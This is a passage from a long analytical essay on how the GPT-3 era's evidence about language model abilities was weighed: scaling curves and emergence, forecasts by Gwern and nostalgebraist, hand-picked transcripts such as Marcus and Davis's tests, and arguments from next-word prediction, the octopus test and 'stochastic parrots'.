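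The commenter dxu saw sudden improvements in many of the same plots and listed eight: BoolQ, CB, RTE, WSC, arithmetic, SQuAD v2, the third round of ANLI and the removal of inserted symbols. dxu also pointed out that a curve may be flat because the design is unsuited to the task, or because the model is still too small and a jump is yet to come. After looking at the plots again, nostalgebraist replied that the supposed jumps were indistinguishable from noise.

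The sizes of the tests partly settle this. The CB development set has fewer than 60 questions and the WSC set has 104, so sampling alone gives standard errors of nearly 7 and 5 percentage points. The random choice of demonstrations adds more error. Noise is therefore a good explanation for those two curves, but it cannot explain the curves for arithmetic, with 2,000 problems per test, or symbol removal, with 10,000 words. Their standard errors are about 1 point and half a point. The improvement on ANLI was also several times its standard error.

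WiC, the word-meaning test on which GPT-3 did no better than guessing, shows the risk of extrapolating from a flat curve. nostalgebraist thought the gap with fine-tuned models was unlikely to close. According to another comment on the post, Matt Brockman later closed half of that gap just by rewriting the prompt. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance on WiC with a single demonstration. The flat curve had reflected both a poor prompt and a model that was too small.

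In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism, including the objection to the term "meta-learning", but retracted the claim that the paper was about the least interesting one imaginable on transformers. nostalgebraist now thought that learning what happens at a much larger scale was valuable even if nothing new appeared. nostalgebraist had also assumed that few-shot prompting was only a way to study the model, and was surprised when OpenAI released GPT-3 as a product that people used by writing prompts.

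### A more capable model or a better guesser

nostalgebraist made a broader argument the following year, in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). To succeed on a few-shot test, a model has to work out which task the prompt is asking for and then do it. Larger models tend to be better at both. When a score rises with size, people usually conclude that the model has become better at the task, but it may only have become better at guessing what the task is.

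Experiments by another pseudonymous writer, janus, supported this for translation. When GPT-3 failed to translate from French without demonstrations, the output was often a blank line or the original French rather than a bad translation. The standard score averages such failures with good translations, so a model that translates well half the time can get the same score as one that always translates poorly. Demonstrations seemed to help mainly by making it clear that the task was translation. janus also found that larger models benefited more from the bare instruction, so demonstrations accounted for a smaller share of their total improvement.

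nostalgebraist also pointed out that on most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot scores suggested, or an enormous increase in size had achieved very little. Prompting could not show which.

The proposed remedy was "ecological" evaluation, which uses training to give a model an incentive to display an ability. An experimenter testing whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end. A language model has no comparable incentive by default, because its training rewards it for predicting how a text continues, mistakes included. To provide one, researchers can attach a small component to the model and train that component on the task, or make the model part of a larger system that earns rewards for using the information in the model. If the model has the ability, this training should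 make it observable.

With this approach, the extra training might teach the ability instead of revealing it. nostalgebraist doubted that this mattered much, because adjusting only a tiny fraction of a model's weights works nearly as well as adjusting all of them. Another commenter objected that training could also fail to bring out an ability the model has. nostalgebraist agreed that the method gives only a lower bound, as any test of ability does, but argued that training at least pushes the system to use whatever helps.

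The comparison with BERT does not count against GPT-3's breadth, because each fine-tuned BERT is a separate model trained for a single task, while GPT-3 did all the tasks with one set of weights. The comparison does show that the individual tasks did not require a huge model, which is evidence against treating a high score on any of them as a sign of new intelligence. Ecological tests replace the prompt with training, so they cannot measure how well a model learns a new task from a prompt.

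Nostalgebraist published the essay with corrections months after writing it. The claim that no one knew what GPT-style models could do under ecological testing had been wrong, because P-tuning already existed. This method replaces some of the words in a prompt with lists of numbers and adjusts those numbers by training. With P-tuning, GPT-style models matched BERT-style models of similar size on SuperGLUE, so their poor results with ordinary prompts had badly understated what they could do. At the time, nostalgebraist knew of no such test on a model as large as GPT-3.

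### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Another correction was to nostalgebraist's claim that arithmetic was the only known case of an ability appearing suddenly with scale. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tasks, included two more, both at around 100 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues gathered many such cases in 2022, including arithmetic and WiC. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They also observed that on some of these tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even while accuracy stayed flat.

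Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed this point in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

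When only complete answers count, a model that improves steadily from 30% to 60% accuracy per digit seems to make almost no progress, while the same improvement again, from 60% to 90%, looks like a breakthrough. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, and most of the apparent jump in performance became a gradual rise. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing strict enough scoring.

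janus had done a similar calculation in a comment on the 2021 essay and drawn a different lesson from it. On a task that takes 100 correct steps in a row, a model that gets 90% of steps right almost never succeeds, one that gets 99% right succeeds 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right succeeds about 90% of the time. The underlying improvement is gradual, but someone who needs the task done goes from a useless tool to a reliable one. Schaeffer and colleagues' result therefore does not make the jumps unimportant. It undermines the idea that the model has suddenly acquired something it entirely lacked before.

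OpenAI researchers reported that models with about 100 million parameters identify every president as George Washington, and that only models with about 3 billion get the order of the presidents right. nostalgebraist later gave GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates and checked how highly they ranked each correct name. Even when the smaller models' top-ranked name was wrong, the correct one was often in their top ten.

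The scoring rule does not explain everything, though. As the previous section showed, GPT-3's addition got worse on longer numbers faster than a constant error rate per digit would predict. One likely reason is how numbers split into tokens. Gwern noted that adding commas to the numbers markedly improved five-digit addition. Chance in training also matters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many small transformers that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks the models either largely succeeded or largely failed, and the odds of success rose gradually with size. A series with one model of each size could therefore show a smooth rise or a sudden jump by chance, even when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. The curves that dxu and nostalgebraist argued over had only one model at each size.

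Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covered models spanning five orders of magnitude in computing power and found that overall performance on BIG-Bench and on the exam questions of MMLU followed a fairly smooth S-curve. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published data on individual tasks and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. A forecaster can therefore predict roughly how capable a larger model will be overall without knowing which tasks it will be able to do.

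### How the forecasts fared

Finnveden made the most precise forecast. All eight GPT-3 models had trained on the same amount of text, which was far more than the small ones needed according to the scaling laws of the time, so plotting scores against model size would have understated the benefits of scaling. Finnveden instead related benchmark scores to loss and used Kaplan and colleagues' laws to estimate how much computing power a lower loss would require. Near-perfect scores appeared to need at least a thousand times more computing power, and more likely 100,000 to a million times more.

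The trend held up well, but progress took less computing power than expected. In 2023, OpenAI did not disclose how much it had used to train GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates only about 60 times GPT-3's total. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, where people score 95.6%. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, it scored 87.5%, short of the human score of about 94%. Finnveden later redrew the graphs using Hoffmann and colleagues' more efficient balance of model size and data. GPT-4's average on the four benchmarks available then matched the trend. It beat the forecast on one, matched it on another and fell short on two.

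Gwern projected loss directly. The line fitted to the GPT-3 models gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3 and 1.24 for a model with a thousand times the computing power, a drop of 28%. He believed GPT-3 had made its large gains by halving GPT-2's loss, and he asked what a further drop of this size might bring. But he seems to have mixed up his units. His figure of 3.3 for GPT-2 is in bits, while GPT-3's 1.73 is in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 had reduced it by only a quarter. The correction helps his case, because the gains that impressed him had come from a smaller drop than the one he was projecting.

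Gwern was right in his broader expectation that scaling would continue and keep producing gains, which few others expected at the time. He was wrong that GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out later that year, and he now calls this his most important wrong prediction. In the same piece, he correctly suggested that automated theorem proving might be near a breakthrough.

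nostalgebraist's 2021 forecast has fared worse. It held that larger language models would be "highly impactful, but banal" and that they "won't be 'smart' in any way that GPT-3 is not". They would make the same absurd mistakes, only less often, and little would come of their abstract reasoning. AI systems have since won gold medals at the mathematical olympiad and proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Nobody could call that banal, and it is hard to describe as GPT-3's abilities with the noise removed.

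Still, those systems differ from GPT-3 in more than size. In reply to janus, nostalgebraist described human reasoning as a "babbler" that produces ideas and a "critic" that can throw them out and start again. GPT-3 had no critic, so after writing a bad step it could only continue from there. nostalgebraist thought a language model would probably reason better as part of a larger system. janus agreed that GPT-3 had these weaknesses but saw it as the starting point for such a system, and expected people to overcome them by building around it. Reasoning models, which learn to check and revise their work before answering, now provide much of what the missing critic would have done. Their success bears out janus's optimism and also fits nostalgebraist's view that plain text prediction lacked something.

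### Faster progress, and more than one cause

Gwern's projection of 1.24 is difficult to check because companies rarely publish the loss of their best models, and figures for different texts or tokenizers are not comparable. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) tracks how well its base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. (Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss.) The evaluation organisation METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

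If loss has fallen that fast, pretraining has not hit a wall, at least for code. But it would be hard to attribute the change to scale. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, if computing power had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow 4⁷-fold, or about 16,000-fold, a year for loss to fall seven times as fast. Better training methods or better data would much more plausibly explain most of the change.

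The same difficulty affects nearly every comparison between GPT-3 and a recent model. Since GPT-3, developers have changed the balance between parameters and text, trained models on human preferences, used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason, and let them work for much longer before answering. Gwern allowed for such changes in his 2020 forecasts, imagining giant transformers at the centre of systems that also learned by reinforcement and planned ahead. In 2025 he added a note saying that this had roughly happened. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers need models that share a design and training recipe and differ only in size and data, tested before any further training. The eight GPT-3 models came close to this. The best-known systems of 2026 differ in more than size and data, so their success shows what scale can do in combination with newer methods, but not how far it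 would have gone alone.

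## Hand-picked successes and failures

Scaling curves summarise results on thousands of test questions, but much of the public argument about GPT-3 was over single transcripts, each consisting of a prompt and the model's output. Like a medical case report on one patient, a transcript can show that something happened, and a good one can suggest why, but it can't show how often it happens.

### Gwern's poems and parodies

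In June 2020 Gwern, a proponent of the scaling hypothesis, got access to GPT-3 and began publishing what it wrote: poems, puns, science fiction, dialogues and parodies of well-known authors. He had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry, and judged that GPT-3 wrote better poems without any fine-tuning. He concluded that GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a description or a few examples, and that writing prompts had become a new kind of programming.

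The samples are good evidence of breadth, but Gwern chose them. With GPT-2, he had read 50 to 100 poems to find one worth keeping. With GPT-3, once he had the prompt right, about one in five was good enough, and perhaps one in three. These ratios are rough, and Gwern was judging the poems himself, knowing which model had written them. They are still more informative than the poems. If a model writes a good poem with probability p, the chance of getting at least one in n attempts is:

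1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that writes a good poem only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of producing at least one in 100 attempts. A reader who sees only that poem can't tell whether the model succeeds 2% of the time or a third of the time.

GPT-3 kept drifting from parodies into one-line book reviews or fan fiction, so Gwern stopped this by writing the first two or three sentences of a parody himself. That is a legitimate use of a prompt, but those sentences supply the tone and the premise, which are much of what people admire in a parody. GPT-3 also repeated memorised text. When Gwern asked for new versions of "Jabberwocky", it always reproduced chunks of the original, even after he added lines in which the sword bounced off the monster. He could spot this because the poem is famous, but text copied from an obscure source would look original.

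It is still hard to say how much of a poem is the model's work. In *Human Perception at a Red Light* (2026), Gwern had GPT-5.4 Pro rewrite a poem, then put the new versions through several rounds of revision, using scansion and criticism from other models. He thought the results improved on the original, though mostly in local ways, and that models writing poetry on their own still needed pressure. For *Craneyard* (2026), he published many intermediate outputs, so readers can see some of what the finished poem leaves out.

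### Marcus and Davis's failures

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, drew the opposite conclusion in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which MIT Technology Review published in August 2020. They wrote the openings of little stories and had GPT-3 continue them. They sorted its failures into errors in biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning, errors in keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs.

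In one story given to GPT-3, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You have a cold and can't smell anything, but you are thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis attributed this to word association, since phrases like that often follow a description of someone drinking a liquid they can't smell.

The full list of tests, which Marcus and Davis (2020) put online as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, contains better evidence for their explanation. They also ran the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. With GPT-3 set to always produce the most probable continuation, the drinker ended up in hospital all three times, and Marcus and Davis scored these as successes. But the drinker fared even worse with the harmless drink, so the three successes probably owe more to the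 story's structure than to anything GPT-3 had learned about bleach. That structure could mislead a person too, because the story emphasizes that the drinker can't smell, and Gwern warned prompt writers that including irrelevant details in a story implies that they matter.

The way Marcus and Davis selected their prompts is a bigger problem. They designed the prompts to be difficult and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that used a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game answered sensibly and kept no record of those. Because OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, then ran 157 tests for them, using about 80 distinct prompts, most of them at two settings. GPT-3 passed 71 of the tests, failed 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. Marcus and Davis wrote that the tests were not a representative sample of anything and that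 the totals were "essentially meaningless". This disclaimer is in the online list, while the magazine article mentions a small sample but not the screening.

nostalgebraist agreed that the totals were meaningless and argued that the selection made the individual results highly misleading as well. For all anyone knew, there had been a hundred unrecorded successes for every recorded failure. The missing number matters a great deal. Suppose GPT-3 passed 45% of the 80 prompts that remained and would have passed all the ones that Marcus and Davis dropped. If they dropped 20, its success rate on the whole set would be 56%. If they dropped 800, it would be 95%.

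nostalgebraist also objected to the grading. In another story, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, which Marcus and Davis marked as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. nostalgebraist pointed out that nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either.

People don't always give the expected answers to these prompts. In a third story, a lawyer due in court has stained trousers and a clean, stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3's continuation had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court. For *Humans vs. Gary Marcus vs. Slate Star Codex*, Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of language models, gave the same opening to 15 people, and six also chose the bathing suit. Several were obviously joking, but nothing in the prompt they and GPT-3 were given indicated that it was a test of reasoning.

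The failures support the article's practical advice not to trust GPT-3 about mixing drinks or moving furniture, since a few plain mistakes are enough to show that a system is unreliable. But a few mistakes don't support the much stronger claim that GPT-3 had "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world, which is a claim about every possible prompt.

### When a failure counts as evidence

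Gwern responded to such tests by arguing that samples can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. He thought the important question was whether any prompt works, not whether a particular one does. He compared prompting a model to giving an IQ test, which is easy to fail on purpose but hard to ace by accident. Arram Sabeti took the same view in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020), writing that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

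Marcus and Davis had expected this reply. They reported that GPT-3 gave the right answer about the grape juice when the prompt first explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, then offered a choice between "dangerous" and "safe". They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a strong reason not to rely on GPT-3, but weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

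The result from the reworded prompt is poor evidence of that ability, though, because the prompt offered only two options and the article gives no result for bleach in the same format. A model that called every mixture safe would have passed. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, has a similar weakness. It tests GPT-3 on Marcus's old examples of GPT-2 failures, using a prompt that presents the answers as coming from the physicist Stephen Hawking. That prompt is fair help, since it only signals that the answers should be correct. But the first question in the transcript is how many cookies there are on two plates with one cookie each, and a model that copied the number of plates would give the same reply as GPT-3, "Two, of course."

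A good output shows that a model has an ability only if the output is unlikely to have come from luck, copying or the prompt itself. The evidence is much stronger when one prompt works across a whole test, as the rewritten prompt for WiC did.

Without some limit, Gwern's principle makes claims of ability impossible to refute, because a defender can always blame a failure on the prompt's wording. Someone who keeps rewriting a prompt until the right answer appears must already know that answer, so the final transcript partly reflects that person's knowledge. A fairer procedure is to develop the prompt on one set of questions and then use it unchanged on another. If capable people try hard and the model still fails, that is evidence, though not proof, that it lacks the ability.

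Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity, the problem of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s, and looked at the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. They stayed almost exactly equal however many demonstrations he added. This is stronger evidence than a single wrong answer, which could have been a slip, because the probabilities showed no sign that GPT-3 was learning from the examples, at least in that format.

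Sceptics can make their position just as hard to refute. In a 2022 essay, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. A determined tester with unlimited attempts could find failures in almost anyone. Marcus acknowledged that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring errors per attempt, and a useful bet would have been about that rate.

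### Asking the same questions again

Published failures often disappear in later models. In January 2022 the economist Gary Smith reported that GPT-3 gave contradictory answers about whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. When he asked again in March, GPT-3 advised against it both times, and it also handled two of Marcus and Davis's stories well. Other answers improved from one day to the next. Smith suspected that OpenAI's contractors were correcting bad answers by hand, and the statistician Andrew Gelman repeated the theory on his blog.

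Gelman later added a correction. About 40 contractors had produced training data for a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, but an OpenAI spokesperson denied that anyone was editing its answers, and Smith said he had been mistaken. The overnight changes could have happened without an editor, because GPT-3's output was partly random. One of Gelman's readers repeatedly asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat and got a range of answers, including that either would do. The episode shows that answers to published questions had improved, and fine-tuning is a likely reason, but it isn't evidence that anyone had corrected those particular answers. Even if the denial is accurate, published failures could have ended up in later training data.

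In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that larger models would solve this kind of problem. He reran six of the Technology Review failures on a newer GPT-3 and scored it at four and a half out of six. Davis and Marcus (2022) responded with *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, for which they reran 80 prompts, including the old successes. The success rate rose only from 45% to 50%, a difference small enough to be chance. Some answers got worse, including one to a question about how many frogs were left on a log, which GPT-3 had answered correctly in 2020.

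Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not decline. Randomness adds to this bias, because a model with a 45% chance of answering each prompt correctly will get about 45% of its failures right on a second try, even if the model hasn't changed. The newer GPT-3 had also been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so even a real improvement would not show the effect of size alone.

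The improvement was much clearer with GPT-4. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) tested it on all 15 prompts from Alexander's post, which had come from Marcus's critiques of GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-4 answered every one correctly. In *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, Davis and Marcus accepted that newer models no longer made GPT-3's specific mistakes, but wrote that new mistakes kept turning up. In one of Davis's tests, a model's answer implied that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth.

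By 2023, however, the old prompts had been on the web for up to three years. Some commenters on the GPT-4 post suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on these prompts. Another replied that the web pages mostly showed GPT-3's bad endings, which would not obviously teach a model to write good ones. But the pages also include Marcus and Davis's comments, which often explain the right answer, such as turning the dining table on its side to get it through the door. One person reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is limited evidence against simple memorisation.

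A close variant of a famous question is a better test than the question itself, because developers have a strong reason to fix failures on the famous one and its answer spreads across the web. In 2026 ChatGPT's official account announced that it could now count the letter "r" in "strawberry", which chatbots had been known for years to get wrong. Users then found that it failed on "cranberry", according to the technology news site TechRadar. These posts are hand-picked too, but they show that success on the well-known word did not guarantee success on a similar one.

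### Counting the attempts

Reporting what was left out takes little effort. Sabeti printed the first five stories that GPT-3 wrote for each of four prompts, and said he had excluded 4 of 24 outputs because they weren't stories. Davis described the transcripts in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and noted that he had omitted about ten correct answers to one of the stories.

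Repeated trials can show how often a model fails and how much the failure depends on the prompt, which a single transcript cannot. One question that spread in 2026 was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a Mastodon user asked four chatbots, and all four said to walk, which would leave the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes such answers to the stated distance, which draws attention away from the purpose of the trip. But the failure depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nearly the same question, with 20 trials in each of three settings. The model said to drive in all 20 trials with a short template for structured reasoning, but in only 6 when the template was embedded in one longer prompt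 and in none when it was embedded in another.

With the short template alone, Claude answered correctly in all 100 further trials. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is about 3%. That bound applies only to this question with this prompt. As *BrainBench* (2026) points out, a single question can expose a gap in a model's reasoning but cannot show how wide the gap is.

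A single transcript can refute a claim that a model always does something or, if the output isn't copied or lucky, a claim that it never does. To show that a model usually succeeds, has improved or does as well as people, researchers need many questions, chosen without looking at the model's answers. Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues did this in *INTUIT* for the kinds of physical and social reasoning that interested Marcus and Davis. They used a program to generate new stories and tested 147 people and four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The people generally did better, which supports Marcus and Davis's doubts about models of that period more firmly than any of their own transcripts do.

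## Arguments from next-word prediction

Some arguments about generality are based on how language models are trained rather than on their test results. One is that a system able to predict text well enough must have most human abilities. The opposing argument is that text alone can't teach a system what words mean, however well it predicts. People were making both arguments by the end of 2020 and still do.

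### The argument from perfect prediction

In the 2021 essay on why larger models may disappoint, nostalgebraist set out the enthusiasts' case in four steps before attacking it:

1. Loss will keep falling. More data and computing power are enough to lower it, without new ideas, so somebody will do it.
2. Loss could fall all the way to the true randomness of text, which is what remains after a model has learned every pattern, however difficult.
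3. A model that had learned every pattern would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
4. As loss falls, the abilities arrive soon enough to matter.

A standard result in information theory makes the middle steps more precise. If text follows a distribution P and the model's predictions follow Q, the average loss has two parts:

loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that even a perfect predictor would face. D(P‖Q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. A model whose loss is at the floor must give the right probabilities after every passage that people might write. nostalgebraist's examples of such passages include a textbook on étale cohomology (a branch of advanced geometry) and a debate between leading economists, each with their own novel arguments and biases. A model that can't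 produce such texts also predicts them less well than a perfect predictor would, so its loss is above the floor.

Gwern's version, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, describes what a model learns on the way down. His figures are approximate and in bits per character.

| Loss | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; it guesses at random |
| 5 | How common letters and spaces are |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, and basic punctuation |
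| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| 0.7 | As much as people, who score about this on the same task |

Gwern argues that the last few tenths of a bit of improvement in next-word prediction depend on most of what people call intelligence. This includes keeping track of whether a character is alive, realising that ice cream won't melt in a freezer, and following a dozen dinner guests as they scheme against each other.

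The third step is persuasive, but it supports claims of breadth better than claims of novelty. The formula weights each passage by how often it occurs, so it does not constrain a model's predictions after text that nobody would write. It does cover some novelty, because people write about problems that are new to them. The target is also human writing, including its errors, so a perfect predictor would continue a weak student's essay with similar mistakes, even if it could do better.

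### Why the fourth step carries the weight

nostalgebraist accepted the first three steps. They describe where the process could end, but not how long it would take. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times more computing power, the argument is important now. If it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times more, it isn't. The abilities people care about might also lie in the very last sliver of loss, where the differences are too small to measure.

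According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, if model size and data grow in the best proportion, the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks in proportion to training compute raised to the power of about −0.15. Closing 90% of the gap takes about three million times as much compute, and closing 90% of what remains takes another three-million-fold increase.

Gwern's sentence about Janelle showed how little one ability can change the loss, and a rarer skill changes it even less. Suppose one token in a million depends on some skill, and a model without the skill gives the correct token a probability of 1% instead of nearly 100%. The missing skill raises the model's average loss by less than 0.000005, so the point at which a larger model acquired it would not be visible on a scaling curve.

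Gwern had the same doubt and compared the argument to AIXI, a theoretical agent that solves AI on paper but needs a computer larger than the universe. He thought learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing facts without getting better at abstraction. GPT-3 changed his mind because it seemed much more capable than GPT-2. nostalgebraist pointed out that the enthusiasts' case usually depends entirely on this comparison. The fourth step is therefore an empirical claim, and the evidence for it has all the problems of few-shot scores and selected transcripts.

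nostalgebraist also used the training objective to argue the other way. Because loss is logarithmic, raising the probability of a correct token from 1% to 2% lowers it by as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore favours a model's weakest areas, and even small models become passable at almost everything. This is the reasoning behind nostalgebraist's failed forecast that larger models would make the same absurd mistakes, only less often. In one GPT-3 sample, a plot summary of a Harry Potter film has Dumbledore killed and later alive in a hospital wing, then turns into a cheerful review of the film.

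The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the reward for an improvement, not how much of the network's capacity the improvement uses. A procedure such as carrying in addition may help little until a model has room for all of it.

### Chalmers on GPT-3

The philosopher David Chalmers reached a more hopeful conclusion from the same facts about training. In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection of short essays edited by Annette Zimmermann in July 2020, he wrote that GPT-3 was "showing hints of general intelligence". His evidence was mostly its breadth: it could hold a conversation, write simple programs from informal instructions, and play chess and Go, though not especially well. He also mentioned letter-string puzzles, such as working out what "iijjkk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". Melanie Mitchell, who had spent years writing a program for these puzzles called Copycat, tried them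 on GPT-3. It did reasonably well, with answers such as "iijjll", though not as well as Copycat.

Chalmers was fascinated by the possibility of a "mindless path" to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Training only analyses the statistics of language, but he argued that doing this really well requires some of the capacities of general intelligence, and that GPT-3 had developed glimmers of them. That requirement is the third step of the enthusiasts' argument, and the glimmers in GPT-3 are a first sign of the fourth. But Chalmers thought human-level AGI was probably still decades away, and that language models might need other mechanisms for perception and action.

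He was inclined to call GPT-3 intelligent in a weak sense, if intelligence is judged by behaviour, but he left open whether it understood anything, because it never connected its words to perception or action. In a later interview with Washington University in St. Louis, he said that language models had suddenly become good at a great many things and that some science-fiction scenarios were becoming real.

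Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti took the opposite view in 2020. They tested GPT-3 on mathematics, semantics and ethics, judged that it had failed, and called any interpretation of it as the start of general AI "merely uninformed science fiction". *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to their paper, argues that the three tests were significantly flawed. Chalmers was interested in where the method would lead, and one model's failures could not show that, even on better tests.

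### The octopus

Chalmers left the question of understanding open, but Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, thought that the training task settled it. They argued that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way, even in principle, to learn meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Their conclusion depends on two definitions. *Climbing towards NLU* uses "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings, and defines meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate by it. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, meaning is a set of pairs:

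M ⊆ E × I

Training text contains only linguistic expressions. Intents are about things outside language, such as getting someone to open a window, so a system trained only on expressions has no data from which to learn how they pair with intents.

The octopus example illustrates this. *The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs* quotes a retelling from a magazine profile of Bender. A and B, who both speak English, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and studies the signals until it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can send back praise, but it has no idea what a coconut is. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The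 octopus can't help, and A realizes that B isn't the one replying.

It follows from the definitions that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to. But whether this ignorance will show as soon as something new happens, as the story predicts, depends on how much text the octopus has intercepted. The octopus has listened to two people chatting, while a language model trains on survival guides, physics textbooks and many descriptions of bears and sticks. Those texts contain much of what people know about the world.

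Bender and Koller made at least one testable prediction. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they suggested that the problem was beyond any pure language model. GPT-3, which appeared the same year and fits their definition of a language model, correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in its few-shot test. They could reply that a system can add without grasping what numbers mean in their sense. But then their argument no longer implies that a system without that grasp of meaning will fail at any particular task.

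Bender and Koller's argument also directly covers fewer systems than it once did, because developers no longer train most widely used models only to predict strings. Training now includes human ratings, and often images or the results of running code.

### The weak and strong parrot

Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of the paper is about the environmental impact of large models, the biases in web text, and the difficulty of documenting datasets too large for anyone to inspect. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilistic information about how those forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". They warn that readers will see meaning in fluent text because people are used to text written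 by someone with something to say.

This weak thesis restates the argument about form and meaning. It doesn't specify how abstract the "probabilistic information" can be, and a rule of grammar is also information about how forms combine. People now often use the phrase for a stronger thesis, that models use only surface regularities, such as which tokens tend to occur near each other. The paper's wording encouraged this reading by describing the stitching as done "haphazardly". But someone can accept the weak thesis and reject the strong one, and only the strong one makes clear predictions about what models can't do.

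### A direct test of the strong thesis

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the strong thesis with invented languages. Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, had tried something similar in the 2020 collection, giving GPT-3 a task in "Roish", a language she invented. GPT-3 identified the rule. She came to doubt that anyone could easily separate generalising to a new task from combining things already seen. Zimmerman and colleagues made the two easier to separate by describing the rules in plain English, giving no examples of a complete answer, and designing the rules so that correct answers would be very unlikely as ordinary text.

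The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3, and Qwen3, running Qwen3 with its step-by-step "thinking" mode both on and off. Llama was the only base model. Each of these five settings produced 50 outputs per rule, with slight changes in the wording of the prompts. The researchers then searched eight large training datasets for 19 strings typical of the prompts and answers. The only matches were for a paraphrase of one rule, and the retrieved examples were about embroidery files and email links.

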